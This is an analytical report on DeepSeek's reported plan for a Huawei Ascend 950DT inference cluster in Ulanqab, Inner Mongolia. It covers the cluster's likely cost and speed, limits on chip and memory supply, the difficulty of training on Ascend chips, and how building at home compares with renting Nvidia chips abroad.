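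DeepSeek's job advertisements are the closest it has come to confirming the project. In April it sought data center staff in Ulanqab for up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). A later advertisement sought employees to help build a gigawatt-scale campus but did not specify whether they would work in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia. The Ulanqab government also lists DeepSeek among the companies with AI projects in the city. 虎嗅网's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) infers that DeepSeek was probably using other companies' buildings there and now wants its own.

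Cheap electricity is a large part of Ulanqab's appeal. Data centers there can pay about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than 0.6 yuan in much of eastern China, according to 虎嗅网. At those prices, a campus that drew one gigawatt all year would save about 2.2 billion yuan ($320 million). The average temperature of about 4°C also reduces the cost of cooling. Engineers can get there from Beijing in about two hours by train, and a signal takes about four milliseconds to travel to Beijing and back, a delay users would hardly notice.

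On October 12, nearly 30,000 people were working on 22 computing projects in one of Ulanqab's development zones, according to *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 快科技. The article does not say whether DeepSeek's project is one of the 22, and it still describes the data center as a plan. In September, Outlook Business and TechNode, both citing Bloomberg, had written that DeepSeek "is building" it. Some projects in Ulanqab are still waiting for land, so signing a deal there doesn't guarantee a quick start.

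Epoch AI found from satellite images that five buildings on another Ulanqab campus, owned by the data center company VNET, each took about a year from clearing the land to starting operations. Four others there are on track to take about two years. At the faster pace, DeepSeek could clear its land at the end of 2026 and still open on time. At the slower pace, it would have had to start around the end of 2025. It could also meet its opening date by leasing a building that another company had already begun.

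### Cost and financing

DeepSeek has not published a budget. The most common figure in Chinese media, more than 40 billion yuan, covers only the Huawei chips. 虎嗅网's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026) calculates it by multiplying 160,000 chips by a reported asking price of more than 250,000 yuan each, and notes that the final price is not public. 快科技's headline presents this estimate as money that DeepSeek's chief executive has already spent.

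At about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, 250,000 yuan per chip is about $37,000, or $5.9 billion for all 160,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 per chip, or $3.2 billion in total. The lower figure could be right, since a buyer might well get a discount on an order this large, but neither estimate comes from a contract.

Buildings, power equipment and the rest of the campus would cost extra. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center with the most advanced chips at about $50 billion, but Forkast cautions against treating this as DeepSeek's budget. Buildings in Ulanqab and Huawei's chips could cost much less.

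DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026, according to Forkast. At the higher price, the Huawei chips alone would cost about four-fifths of that. DeepSeek has also hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a stock market listing in Shanghai, according to a Reuters report relayed by 虎嗅网. The listing could help pay for the campus, though Reuters' sources described only preparations for it.

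### The Ascend 950DT and the SuperPoD

Huawei announced the chip a year before Bloomberg's report. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech by Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, presented two versions with the same processor but different memory. The memory differs because answering a user involves two stages.

In the first stage, called prefill, the model reads the user's text. It can process many tokens (short fragments of text) at once, so the speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. Huawei designed the cheaper 950PR for prefill. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chips must reread parameters from memory for every token, so memory speed matters more. Huawei designed the 950DT for decode and training.

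The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory and can read 4 terabytes per second, two and a half times as fast as the 950PR. A 1.6-terabyte copy of V4-Pro would just fit on 12 of these chips. In practice, an operator would use more chips, because the memory also has to hold data from users' conversations.

Huawei sells the 950DT as part of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. A full SuperPoD has 8,192 chips in 128 cabinets, plus 32 cabinets of network equipment, and takes up about 1,000 square meters. Optical fibers connect the cabinets. Xu said the chip and the SuperPoD would be available in the fourth quarter of 2026.

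### How fast would the cluster be?

Xu gave a combined speed of 524 exaflops with 8-bit numbers for 64 SuperPoDs. The planned cluster's peak speed follows from that:

64 SuperPoDs × 8,192 chips = 524,288 chips

524 exaflops ÷ 524,288 chips ≈ 1 petaflop per chip

160,000 chips × 1 petaflop = 160 exaflops

One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. This is slightly more than the 977 trillion calculated earlier from a single SuperPoD, because Huawei rounded that SuperPoD's speed down to 8 exaflops.

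The next table compares one chip, a full SuperPoD and the planned cluster, assuming that DeepSeek gets the 144-gigabyte version.

| | One 950DT | Full SuperPoD | 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 1 petaflop | 8 exaflops | 160 exaflops |
| Peak speed, 4-bit | 2 petaflops | 16 exaflops | 320 exaflops |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | About 1,150 terabytes | About 23,000 terabytes |
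| Combined memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | About 33,000 terabytes per second | 640,000 terabytes per second |

The 160,000 chips would fill about 19.5 SuperPoDs. Twenty full SuperPoDs would contain 163,840 chips, which fits Bloomberg's "at least 160,000", though DeepSeek could choose smaller configurations. Twenty would need 3,200 cabinets and take up about 20,000 square meters, nearly three soccer fields. The cluster's peak speed would equal that of about 80,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates roughly the same for Huawei's existing data center elsewhere in Inner Mongolia.

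Even with cooling, the 160,000 Huawei chips would probably leave most of a gigawatt for other hardware. One gigawatt split among them is 6.25 kilowatts per chip, while a modern Nvidia chip uses less than 2 kilowatts including its share of the server. This agrees with Bloomberg's report that the Huawei chips would provide only part of the eventual capacity.

### Why would real output be lower?

The cluster would reach 160 exaflops only if every chip ran at its peak speed all the time. Memory speed alone makes that unlikely during decode. A 950DT can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second but read only 4 trillion bytes from memory, so it must perform 250 operations on each byte to reach its peak speed. An 8-bit parameter is one byte, and the chip uses it for two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. With one user at a time, the chip would run at less than 1 percent of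 its peak speed.

Operators get around this by processing many users' requests together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them, so 125 simultaneous users would in theory keep the arithmetic units fully busy. In practice, the chip also has to read each user's conversation data separately. DeepSeek's models use only some of their parameters for each token, and different users' tokens often need different ones, so fewer users share each read.

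The chips also lose time exchanging data. Huawei's network has several levels, with 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Neighboring chips have fast direct connections, but data for a distant chip must pass through shared parts of the network, where congestion can delay it. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the network performs when thousands of chips communicate at once. An operator can avoid much of the delay by keeping each copy of a model on nearby chips.

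Good software reduces these losses by grouping requests well and moving data while the chips calculate. Epoch AI says the choice of inference software can change the speed more than tenfold on identical hardware, and it considers Huawei's basic chip software far less mature than Nvidia's.

Finally, much of an inference cluster sits idle when few people are using it. DeepSeek charges twice as much for its V4.1 Flash model at peak hours, which suggests that demand varies considerably over the day. Chinese AI data centers use less than 30 percent of their chips' capacity on average, according to 虎嗅网. DeepSeek might use a larger share because it is short of computing power, but 160,000 more chips would be hard to keep busy at night.

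### How many chips can Huawei supply?

Huawei would probably need more than a year to deliver DeepSeek's order, according to Bloomberg's sources. They expected shortages of parts such as advanced memory to limit 2026 production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands. Huawei also has other customers and wants to sell small quantities abroad. If deliveries start when the chip becomes available in late 2026, they would end around the time the campus is due to open, or later.

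The scarce part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Much of what was left doesn't suit the 950DT, so Huawei has to rely on China's young HBM industry and on smuggling.

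Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can get enough HBM for about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. Chinese memory would supply 240,000 of them and smuggled memory 80,000. Epoch calculates the Chinese supply from the production capacity of two memory makers, mainly CXMT, and assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output. It also allows five months between the start of memory production and a finished AI chip. The estimate is uncertain, but it fits Bloomberg's "low hundreds of thousands".

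DeepSeek's order would take up half of those 320,000 chips. But Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will mostly ship a version with 96 gigabytes of memory in 2026, not the 144 gigabytes it announced. If Huawei shipped the larger version instead, the same amount of memory would be enough for only about 213,000 chips, and DeepSeek's order would take up three-quarters of them.

The plan Bloomberg reported does not specify which version of the chip DeepSeek would get. Both have the same peak speed and memory bandwidth, but one has less memory. With that version, a copy of V4-Pro would need at least 17 chips instead of 12, and the whole cluster would have about 15,000 terabytes of memory instead of 23,000, so it could hold fewer conversations at once.

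The supply is smaller than Huawei's total production suggests. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but half of them are 950PRs, which have slower memory, and another 430,000 are older 910Cs. The Next Web reports that Chinese cloud companies ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950s after DeepSeek released V4 in April. Many of those may be 950PRs, since the 950DT was not yet available, but the companies will probably want 950DTs too.

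Supply should improve in 2027. Epoch AI, using forecasts by SemiAnalysis, assumes that CXMT's HBM capacity will nearly double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. Other Chinese chip designers, including Alibaba and Baidu, will compete for that capacity.

DeepSeek might also become less dependent on Huawei. It is reportedly developing its own inference chip with SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The Next Web suggests the Huawei order could be a temporary solution if the project succeeds. But Huawei depends on SMIC too, and a DeepSeek chip with HBM would face the same memory shortage.

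### What already runs on Ascend chips?

DeepSeek is already using Huawei's latest hardware, before the new campus is ready. It runs V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model released in September, on Ascend 950 chips for a substantial number of users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

The software that does this is called DeepInfer. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published a version for both companies' chips on October 20. On December 1, DeepSeek added the code it uses in its own service on Ascend chips. Other companies can use the code, but they would have to supply the parts of the full service that DeepSeek has not released. According to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), these include the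 system that distributes requests among copies of the model.

DeepSeek also published measurements from two hours of operation. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The first token of the answer arrived within 277 milliseconds for half of the requests, and the model then generated about 138 tokens per second for each user, much faster than anyone can read.

The first of those speeds is less remarkable than it looks, because DeepSeek stores the results of earlier calculations and reuses them when the same text appears again, for example when a user adds a question to a long conversation. 科技日报 reports that 97.2 percent of the input was already in this cache, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. The test is still realistic, because long conversations and AI agents repeat a lot of text, but a user who uploads a new book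 would wait longer.

DeepSeek calculated that each chip earned the equivalent of 118 yuan ($17) per hour at off-peak prices, according to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026). At that rate, a chip that cost 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about three months, before electricity and other costs. But the figure covers only two hours, which may not be typical, and DeepSeek chose which period to publish. If 160,000 chips all earned that much around the clock, they would bring in about 165 billion yuan ($24 billion) a year, but DeepSeek would need enormous demand to achieve that.

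DeepSeek said the results proved that chips like Huawei's can provide inference "at the highest standards", according to a paraphrase of its announcement in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). The measurements support the claim that Ascend chips can run a commercial service. They are weaker evidence about the 950DT, because TechNode mentions only "Ascend 950 hardware", which could mean the 950PR. TechNode also doesn't give the number of chips or their location, so the traffic isn't evidence that the new campus has opened early.

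DeepSeek has had more trouble finding enough chips for its larger model, V4-Pro. The company said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many requests it could handle, and that it expected to cut the price considerably once Ascend 950 SuperPoDs arrived in large numbers, according to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Unlike the figure of 160,000 chips, this statement comes from DeepSeek itself, and makes a large order for SuperPoDs more plausible.

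## Why does DeepSeek plan to use Huawei chips for inference and not for training?

DeepSeek has not explained the choice, but it makes sense. Training is much harder to move to new hardware than inference, and DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025. It also has Nvidia chips, whose advantage over Huawei's is greatest in training. But Huawei designed the Ascend 950DT for training too, as 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) notes in its summary of Bloomberg's September report. The choice may be temporary. A Chinese newspaper reported in November that DeepSeek wants to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips.

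### What does training demand of the hardware?

In each training step, the chips measure the model's errors and adjust its parameters. No chip can start the next step until the others have finished, because it needs the updated parameters. When Huawei trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, each step took about 17 seconds, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025). A long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

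The chips also exchange data within each step, because the model is spread over many of them. Huawei's team split each layer's calculations among 8 chips and grouped the layers into 16 consecutive stages, so one copy of the model occupied at least 128 chips. If the connections between chips are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Western hardware leads in these connections, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

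Training also needs more memory than inference. For each parameter, the chips usually store a more precise copy, the latest calculated change and running averages of earlier changes. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so training it this way would take about 26 terabytes, compared with 1.6 terabytes for inference.

Failures are also a bigger problem in training, because one can stop the whole run. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four hours. When a machine fails on the American supercomputer Aurora, engineers have to restart the run without it, according to *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026). Some faulty machines keep running but produce invalid numbers, which can spread through the model and ruin the saved checkpoints.

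New hardware tends to fail more until engineers learn its weaknesses. *SIGMA* (2025) describes training on a new type of accelerator, which it does not identify as Huawei's. Between March and July, the longest run without a failure grew from 24 hours to 80. The average time to resume after a failure fell from two and a half hours to less than ten minutes. DeepSeek would probably need a similar adjustment period with the 950DT.

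Finally, programmers have to rewrite code made for Nvidia's software, CUDA, to work with Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Inference requires this too, but training needs additional routines for calculating changes to the parameters and for combining results across the cluster. Mistakes are also harder to find during training. When engineers move a finished model to new chips, they can compare its answers with those it gave on the old chips. They have no finished version to compare with when training a new model, and a small numerical error can build up over many steps before anyone notices.

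Setting up inference on Huawei chips can be quick by comparison. In early 2025, Huawei and DeepSeek took about three days to install and check DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on more than 3,000 Ascend chips, according to a book cited by 叶.

### Where is Nvidia's lead largest?

According to *Pangu Ultra MoE*, arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can use each parameter it reads from memory for thousands of tokens at once.

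Nvidia's advantage is larger in training than in inference. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, which has about twice the memory speed and five times the arithmetic speed. He estimates that a GB300 delivers about three times as much inference as a 950DT but eight to ten times as much training, because the Ascend chips also lose more time to communication and failures. These figures come from a computer model, and its assumption about how efficiently Ascend chips train is based on older Ascend chips.

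A company with both kinds of chips would therefore do better to train on Nvidia's, even if it could train on Huawei's. By Cunningham's ratios, replacing 1,000 GB300s would take about 3,000 950DTs for inference but 8,000 to 10,000 for training. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would match roughly 50,000 GB300s for inference but only 16,000 to 20,000 for training.

The cluster would be large enough for DeepSeek to use for training. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the 950DTs could complete the main training run of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. But DeepSeek could not use the same chips to serve customers during the run, and it already lacks the computing power to meet demand for V4-Pro.

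### What went wrong with R2?

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, three people told the Financial Times. DeepSeek then had "persistent technical issues" while training a new model, R2, on Ascend chips, according to the newspaper, as cited in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that the team could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

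Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* lists three reported causes: unstable performance, slow connections between chips, and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. All three would cause more problems in training than in inference.

They may not fully explain R2's delay. In June 2025, two months before the Financial Times story, The Information reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance. It also blamed a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025).

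The episode is only weak evidence about the 950DT, which did not exist yet. DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format called FP8, which Huawei's earlier 910C cannot process directly, according to Cunningham. For inference, DeepSeek could get around this by converting the finished model to 8-bit whole numbers. Using whole numbers is riskier in training, where the calculated changes to the model can be extremely small and rounding errors affect every later step. The 950 series supports FP8.

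After R2, DeepSeek still designed V4 partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026).

### What have developers trained on Ascend chips?

Developers have trained several large models on Chinese chips, including two that Huawei trained on its Ascend chips. The main part of training is pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and do particular tasks. In the table, utilization means the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed used for the model's own calculations.

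| Model | Parameters | Training | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 135 billion | Pre-training and post-training | 8,192 Ascend | Over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | 718 billion | Pre-training and post-training | About 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| LongCat 2.0, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Pre-training and post-training | More than 50,000 Chinese chips, maker not named | Not disclosed |
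| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Post-training only | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Not disclosed |

#### Huawei's Pangu models

*Pangu Ultra* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes training a model on 13.2 trillion tokens. Much of the engineering went into reducing idle time. The model's layers run in consecutive stages, so chips in later stages have to wait for earlier ones. Better scheduling cut the share of time lost this way from 30 percent to 7 percent.

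Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters for every token, while Pangu Ultra MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized parts. This takes less arithmetic but moves more data between chips, because the parts sit on different chips. The team's first attempt reached only 18.9 percent utilization. The team raised this to 30 percent by separating data transfers within a machine from those between machines, and by moving data while the chips calculated. DeepSeek's models are also mixtures of experts, so 30 percent is the better guide to what DeepSeek might achieve.

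At that level, the 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. Processing that many would take the same cluster about 250 days, even with a model the size of Huawei's. To finish sooner, DeepSeek would want far more chips, and would then have to keep a much larger cluster synchronized.

#### LongCat 2.0

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model about as large as V4-Pro on more than 35 trillion tokens. It did not name the maker of its chips, but Cunningham infers from their limited memory that they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. Meituan says it completed the run without having to return to an earlier checkpoint, which would be impressive with 50,000 chips. But it did not disclose how long the run took or how often chips failed.

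A common rule of thumb estimates the total arithmetic of pre-training:

total operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token, so training it took about 10²⁵ operations. The same formula gives nearly the same total for Pangu Ultra. Cunningham estimates about 2.4 × 10²⁵ for Kimi K3, although Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. So Chinese chips have probably handled training runs nearly half the size of Kimi K3's, but LongCat performs worse than the leading models.

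#### The post-training of V4-Pro

In June 2026, a team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen reported that it had post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) cites a social media post by the Shenzhen government. The team updated all the model's parameters, whereas less computationally demanding methods change only a small part of a model. DeepSeek was not among the participants named.

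The claim is plausible because a thousand 910Cs have about 128 terabytes of memory, well above the 26 terabytes calculated earlier. But Tom's Hardware points out that the announcement included no benchmarks and didn't state how long the run lasted or how efficient it was. The description could fit a short demonstration as well as a long, useful run.

The run also did not involve pre-training, which needs far more computing power. Much of modern post-training resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, another program scores them, and the chips adjust the parameters to favor the better ones. Generating the answers takes most of the time, and separate groups of chips can do it independently. DeepSeek's inference cluster in Inner Mongolia could therefore do part of a model's training, even if other chips updated the parameters.

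### Which Nvidia chips does DeepSeek train on?

The best-documented figure is the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek's technical report lists for V3. The Information gave a much larger figure for R1, 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including 30,000 H20s. That was more likely the company's whole stock than the number used to train R1, since R1 builds on V3 and would not have needed about 25 times as many chips. TechNode, however, relays it as the number used for training.

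The hardware used to train V4 is disputed. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. That model was presumably V4, which came out in April. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Arab News, which carried the story.

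The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips and claim that it had used Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. When V4 came out, DeepSeek said only that it had optimized the model for Ascend. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on Ascend chips, according to Cunningham, but which stage is unclear. Both Reuters reports could be right if DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Blackwells and did some post-training on Ascend chips.

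DeepSeek is not the named customer in any of the overseas leases described earlier. It had less need to rent because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips, but it could still have rented through an intermediary without attracting attention.

DeepSeek can't count on buying more Nvidia chips legally. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Chinese companies buy the H200, but deliveries were still stalled in February, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek therefore has a strong reason to get training working on Ascend chips, even if it prefers Nvidia for now.

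### Has the plan changed?

On November 3, 2026, the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily cited several unnamed people in the industry as saying that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). 叶 specifies that the plan is for pre-training. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) identifies the 950 series as the main hardware.

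DeepSeek may have changed its plan since Bloomberg's report in September. The software components DeepSeek released for Huawei's Ascend chips on September 30 can support training as well as inference, and one of them handles communication between chips.

Both reports could also be accurate if DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend chips outside the Inner Mongolia campus. The campus is not due to open until late 2027 or early 2028, so a training run in 2027 would probably have to happen elsewhere. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. If they were all 950DTs, a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about five months at the speed Cunningham assumes. DeepSeek would probably want more chips than that, especially since it also needs Ascend chips to serve its users.

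In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. They call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed", a much more favorable view than Epoch AI's. But their forecast could come true even if DeepSeek uses Huawei chips only for inference, because a company with many users can need more chips to serve them than to train its models.

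### What would show that Ascend chips are ready for frontier training?

The best evidence would be a leading model pre-trained entirely on Ascend chips. The developer would need to publish the type and number of chips, their utilization, the length of the run and the time lost to failures, so that outsiders could judge the run's efficiency as well as the model's quality. Running the same job on Nvidia chips would give a direct comparison.

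If DeepSeek announced that it had trained V5 on Ascend chips, outsiders could not confirm this from the finished model. DeepSeek could make the claim more credible by publishing its training code and detailed logs. Another group could then repeat a small part of the run on its own Ascend chips and check whether the speed and errors matched the logs.

Before the final training run, developers test designs and train smaller versions, and Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing power. If DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for its experiments and Ascend chips only for the final run, it would still depend on Nvidia. Even a complete switch would not prove that Ascend chips were as good as Nvidia's, since DeepSeek might have switched only because it could not get enough Nvidia chips.

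## How do renting abroad and building at home compare?

Renting Nvidia chips abroad gives a Chinese company faster chips and better software than building with Huawei chips at home, usually sooner and with far less electricity. Huawei's chips are also scarce, but the US government can't cut off a company's access to chips it already owns in China. The largest companies use both, mainly training models on rented chips abroad and running the finished models at home. Huawei's chips could replace only a small part of the rented computing power in the next year or two.

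### Two clusters with the same peak speed

Two reported plans make a convenient comparison. ByteDance's plan in Malaysia involves about 36,000 Nvidia B200s, and DeepSeek's in Inner Mongolia at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs. Neither company has announced a finished cluster. In total processing performance (TPP), the measure of peak speed in US export rules, the two are almost the same size:

160,000 × 8,000 TPP = 1.28 billion TPP

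1.28 billion ÷ 15,800 ≈ 81,000 H100s

1.28 billion ÷ 36,000 ≈ 36,000 B200s

The figure for the Huawei chip matches the speeds Epoch AI lists. The conversion to B200s is less exact. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, while the TPP figures imply 2.3. At a ratio of 2.5, DeepSeek's chips would equal about 32,000 B200s. The newer B300 gains much more from 4-bit numbers, and at that precision about 24,000 of them would match DeepSeek's cluster.

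| | ByteDance's plan in Malaysia | DeepSeek's plan in Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 36,000 B200s | 160,000 Ascend 950DTs |
| Peak speed | 1.30 billion TPP | 1.28 billion TPP |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 288,000 terabytes per second | 640,000 terabytes per second |
| Power for chips and servers | About 47 to 65 megawatts | About 285 megawatts |
| Hardware cost | More than $2.5 billion for complete systems | $2.6 billion to $5.9 billion for the chips alone |

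TPP doesn't measure memory, where DeepSeek's cluster would have the advantage. Each 950DT reads memory half as fast as a Blackwell chip, but the Huawei cluster would have more than four times as many chips. If its software is good enough, it could therefore be better for inference, which depends mainly on memory speed. The Nvidia cluster would probably be much better for training.

TPP also doesn't measure the connections between chips, and neither Nvidia's design nor Huawei's is better in every respect. In a 72-chip Nvidia rack, every chip can send data to the others at full speed, but between racks each chip gets only a ninth of that speed, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's fast network covers up to 8,192 chips, but they share parts of it and can slow each other down.

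### Cost and electricity

Datasection's three-year contract in Japan works out to about $3.10 per B200 per hour. At that rate, renting 36,000 B200s for three years would cost about $2.9 billion. That price includes electricity, staff and the operator's profit, but the tenant would own none of the equipment at the end.

DeepSeek would keep its chips, but the chips alone might cost that much, not counting the building. None of the cost estimates comes from a contract. The lowest, $2.56 billion or $16,000 per chip, comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), a newsletter item based on a Taiwanese report. The highest uses an asking price, reported in China, of more than 250,000 yuan per chip.

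DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would cost roughly $11 billion in all, based on Epoch AI's figures for a new building on Huawei's own campus at Horinger. Epoch expects the building to add $5.1 billion to the cost of the campus and assumes that Huawei fills about 76 percent of its room for 100,000 chips, which works out to about $67,000 per chip. The estimate is weak because Epoch's method apparently takes no account of what Huawei actually charges, since its figures for every building on the campus come to about $38 million per megawatt.

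Huawei's chips also provide less arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. If the Chinese asking price is more accurate, the B300 is better on both measures.

The difference in electricity is larger. Epoch AI expects the new Horinger building to draw 135 megawatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. A modern Nvidia chip, with its share of the server, draws up to about that much, but DeepSeek would need more than four Huawei chips to match one B200. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would therefore use four to six times as much power as ByteDance's cluster.

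Power is cheap in Ulanqab, where DeepSeek plans to build. At 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running the chips all year would cost about 870 million yuan ($130 million) before cooling, which is little compared with the price of the hardware. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how the huge number of power plants China is building could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power can make up for inefficient chips, but only if Huawei can produce enough of them.

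### Time, software and data

Renting is much faster for a few thousand chips than for tens of thousands. A tenant can start work as soon as an operator has free chips, but for a cluster of 36,000 chips the operator first has to order and install the machines, and the November rule may now add a wait for a license. DeepSeek's campus is due to open in late 2027 or early 2028, and Huawei would need more than a year to deliver the chips.

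Software is another reason to rent. Developers already have years of code for Nvidia's chips, while the software for Chinese chips is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek has shown that a company can get around this for inference if its engineers write much of the code themselves. A smaller company may find it cheaper to pay a foreign operator.

A tenant also has to trust the operator with its data, its training program and the unfinished model. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to, according to Tan. US surveillance law also lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, which gives a Chinese company good reason to prefer a Malaysian or Japanese operator. Secrecy matters less for companies that publish their models' parameters, though they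 may still want to hide their data and methods.

A company that builds at home avoids these risks, as well as China's limits on sending private data abroad.

### Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data center

The best independent evidence of what Chinese companies have built with Huawei chips comes from a site in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Huawei owns the chips there. The site is separate from DeepSeek's planned campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia.

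Cottier and Bye had no access to the buildings, so they started with commercial satellite images. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof indicates how much power the chips below can draw. They counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove. They left out one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. The four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

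The researchers then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans suggested that the blades had moved while the satellite took the picture. The researchers judged from these signs that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026, and they expected the last to start by December.

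The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Huawei's estimated chip sales, assuming that chips went into use four months after their sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. If a 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, the total is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

This estimate has a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000. Huawei may have installed more cooling than it needs, filled fewer racks than assumed, or used some of the space for other work. But the total is plausible, since it would require only about 11 percent of the 910Cs Huawei had sold.

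Even so, Horinger would have only about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The researchers found just two Chinese sites, a VNET campus in Ulanqab and another Huawei site in Wuhu, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

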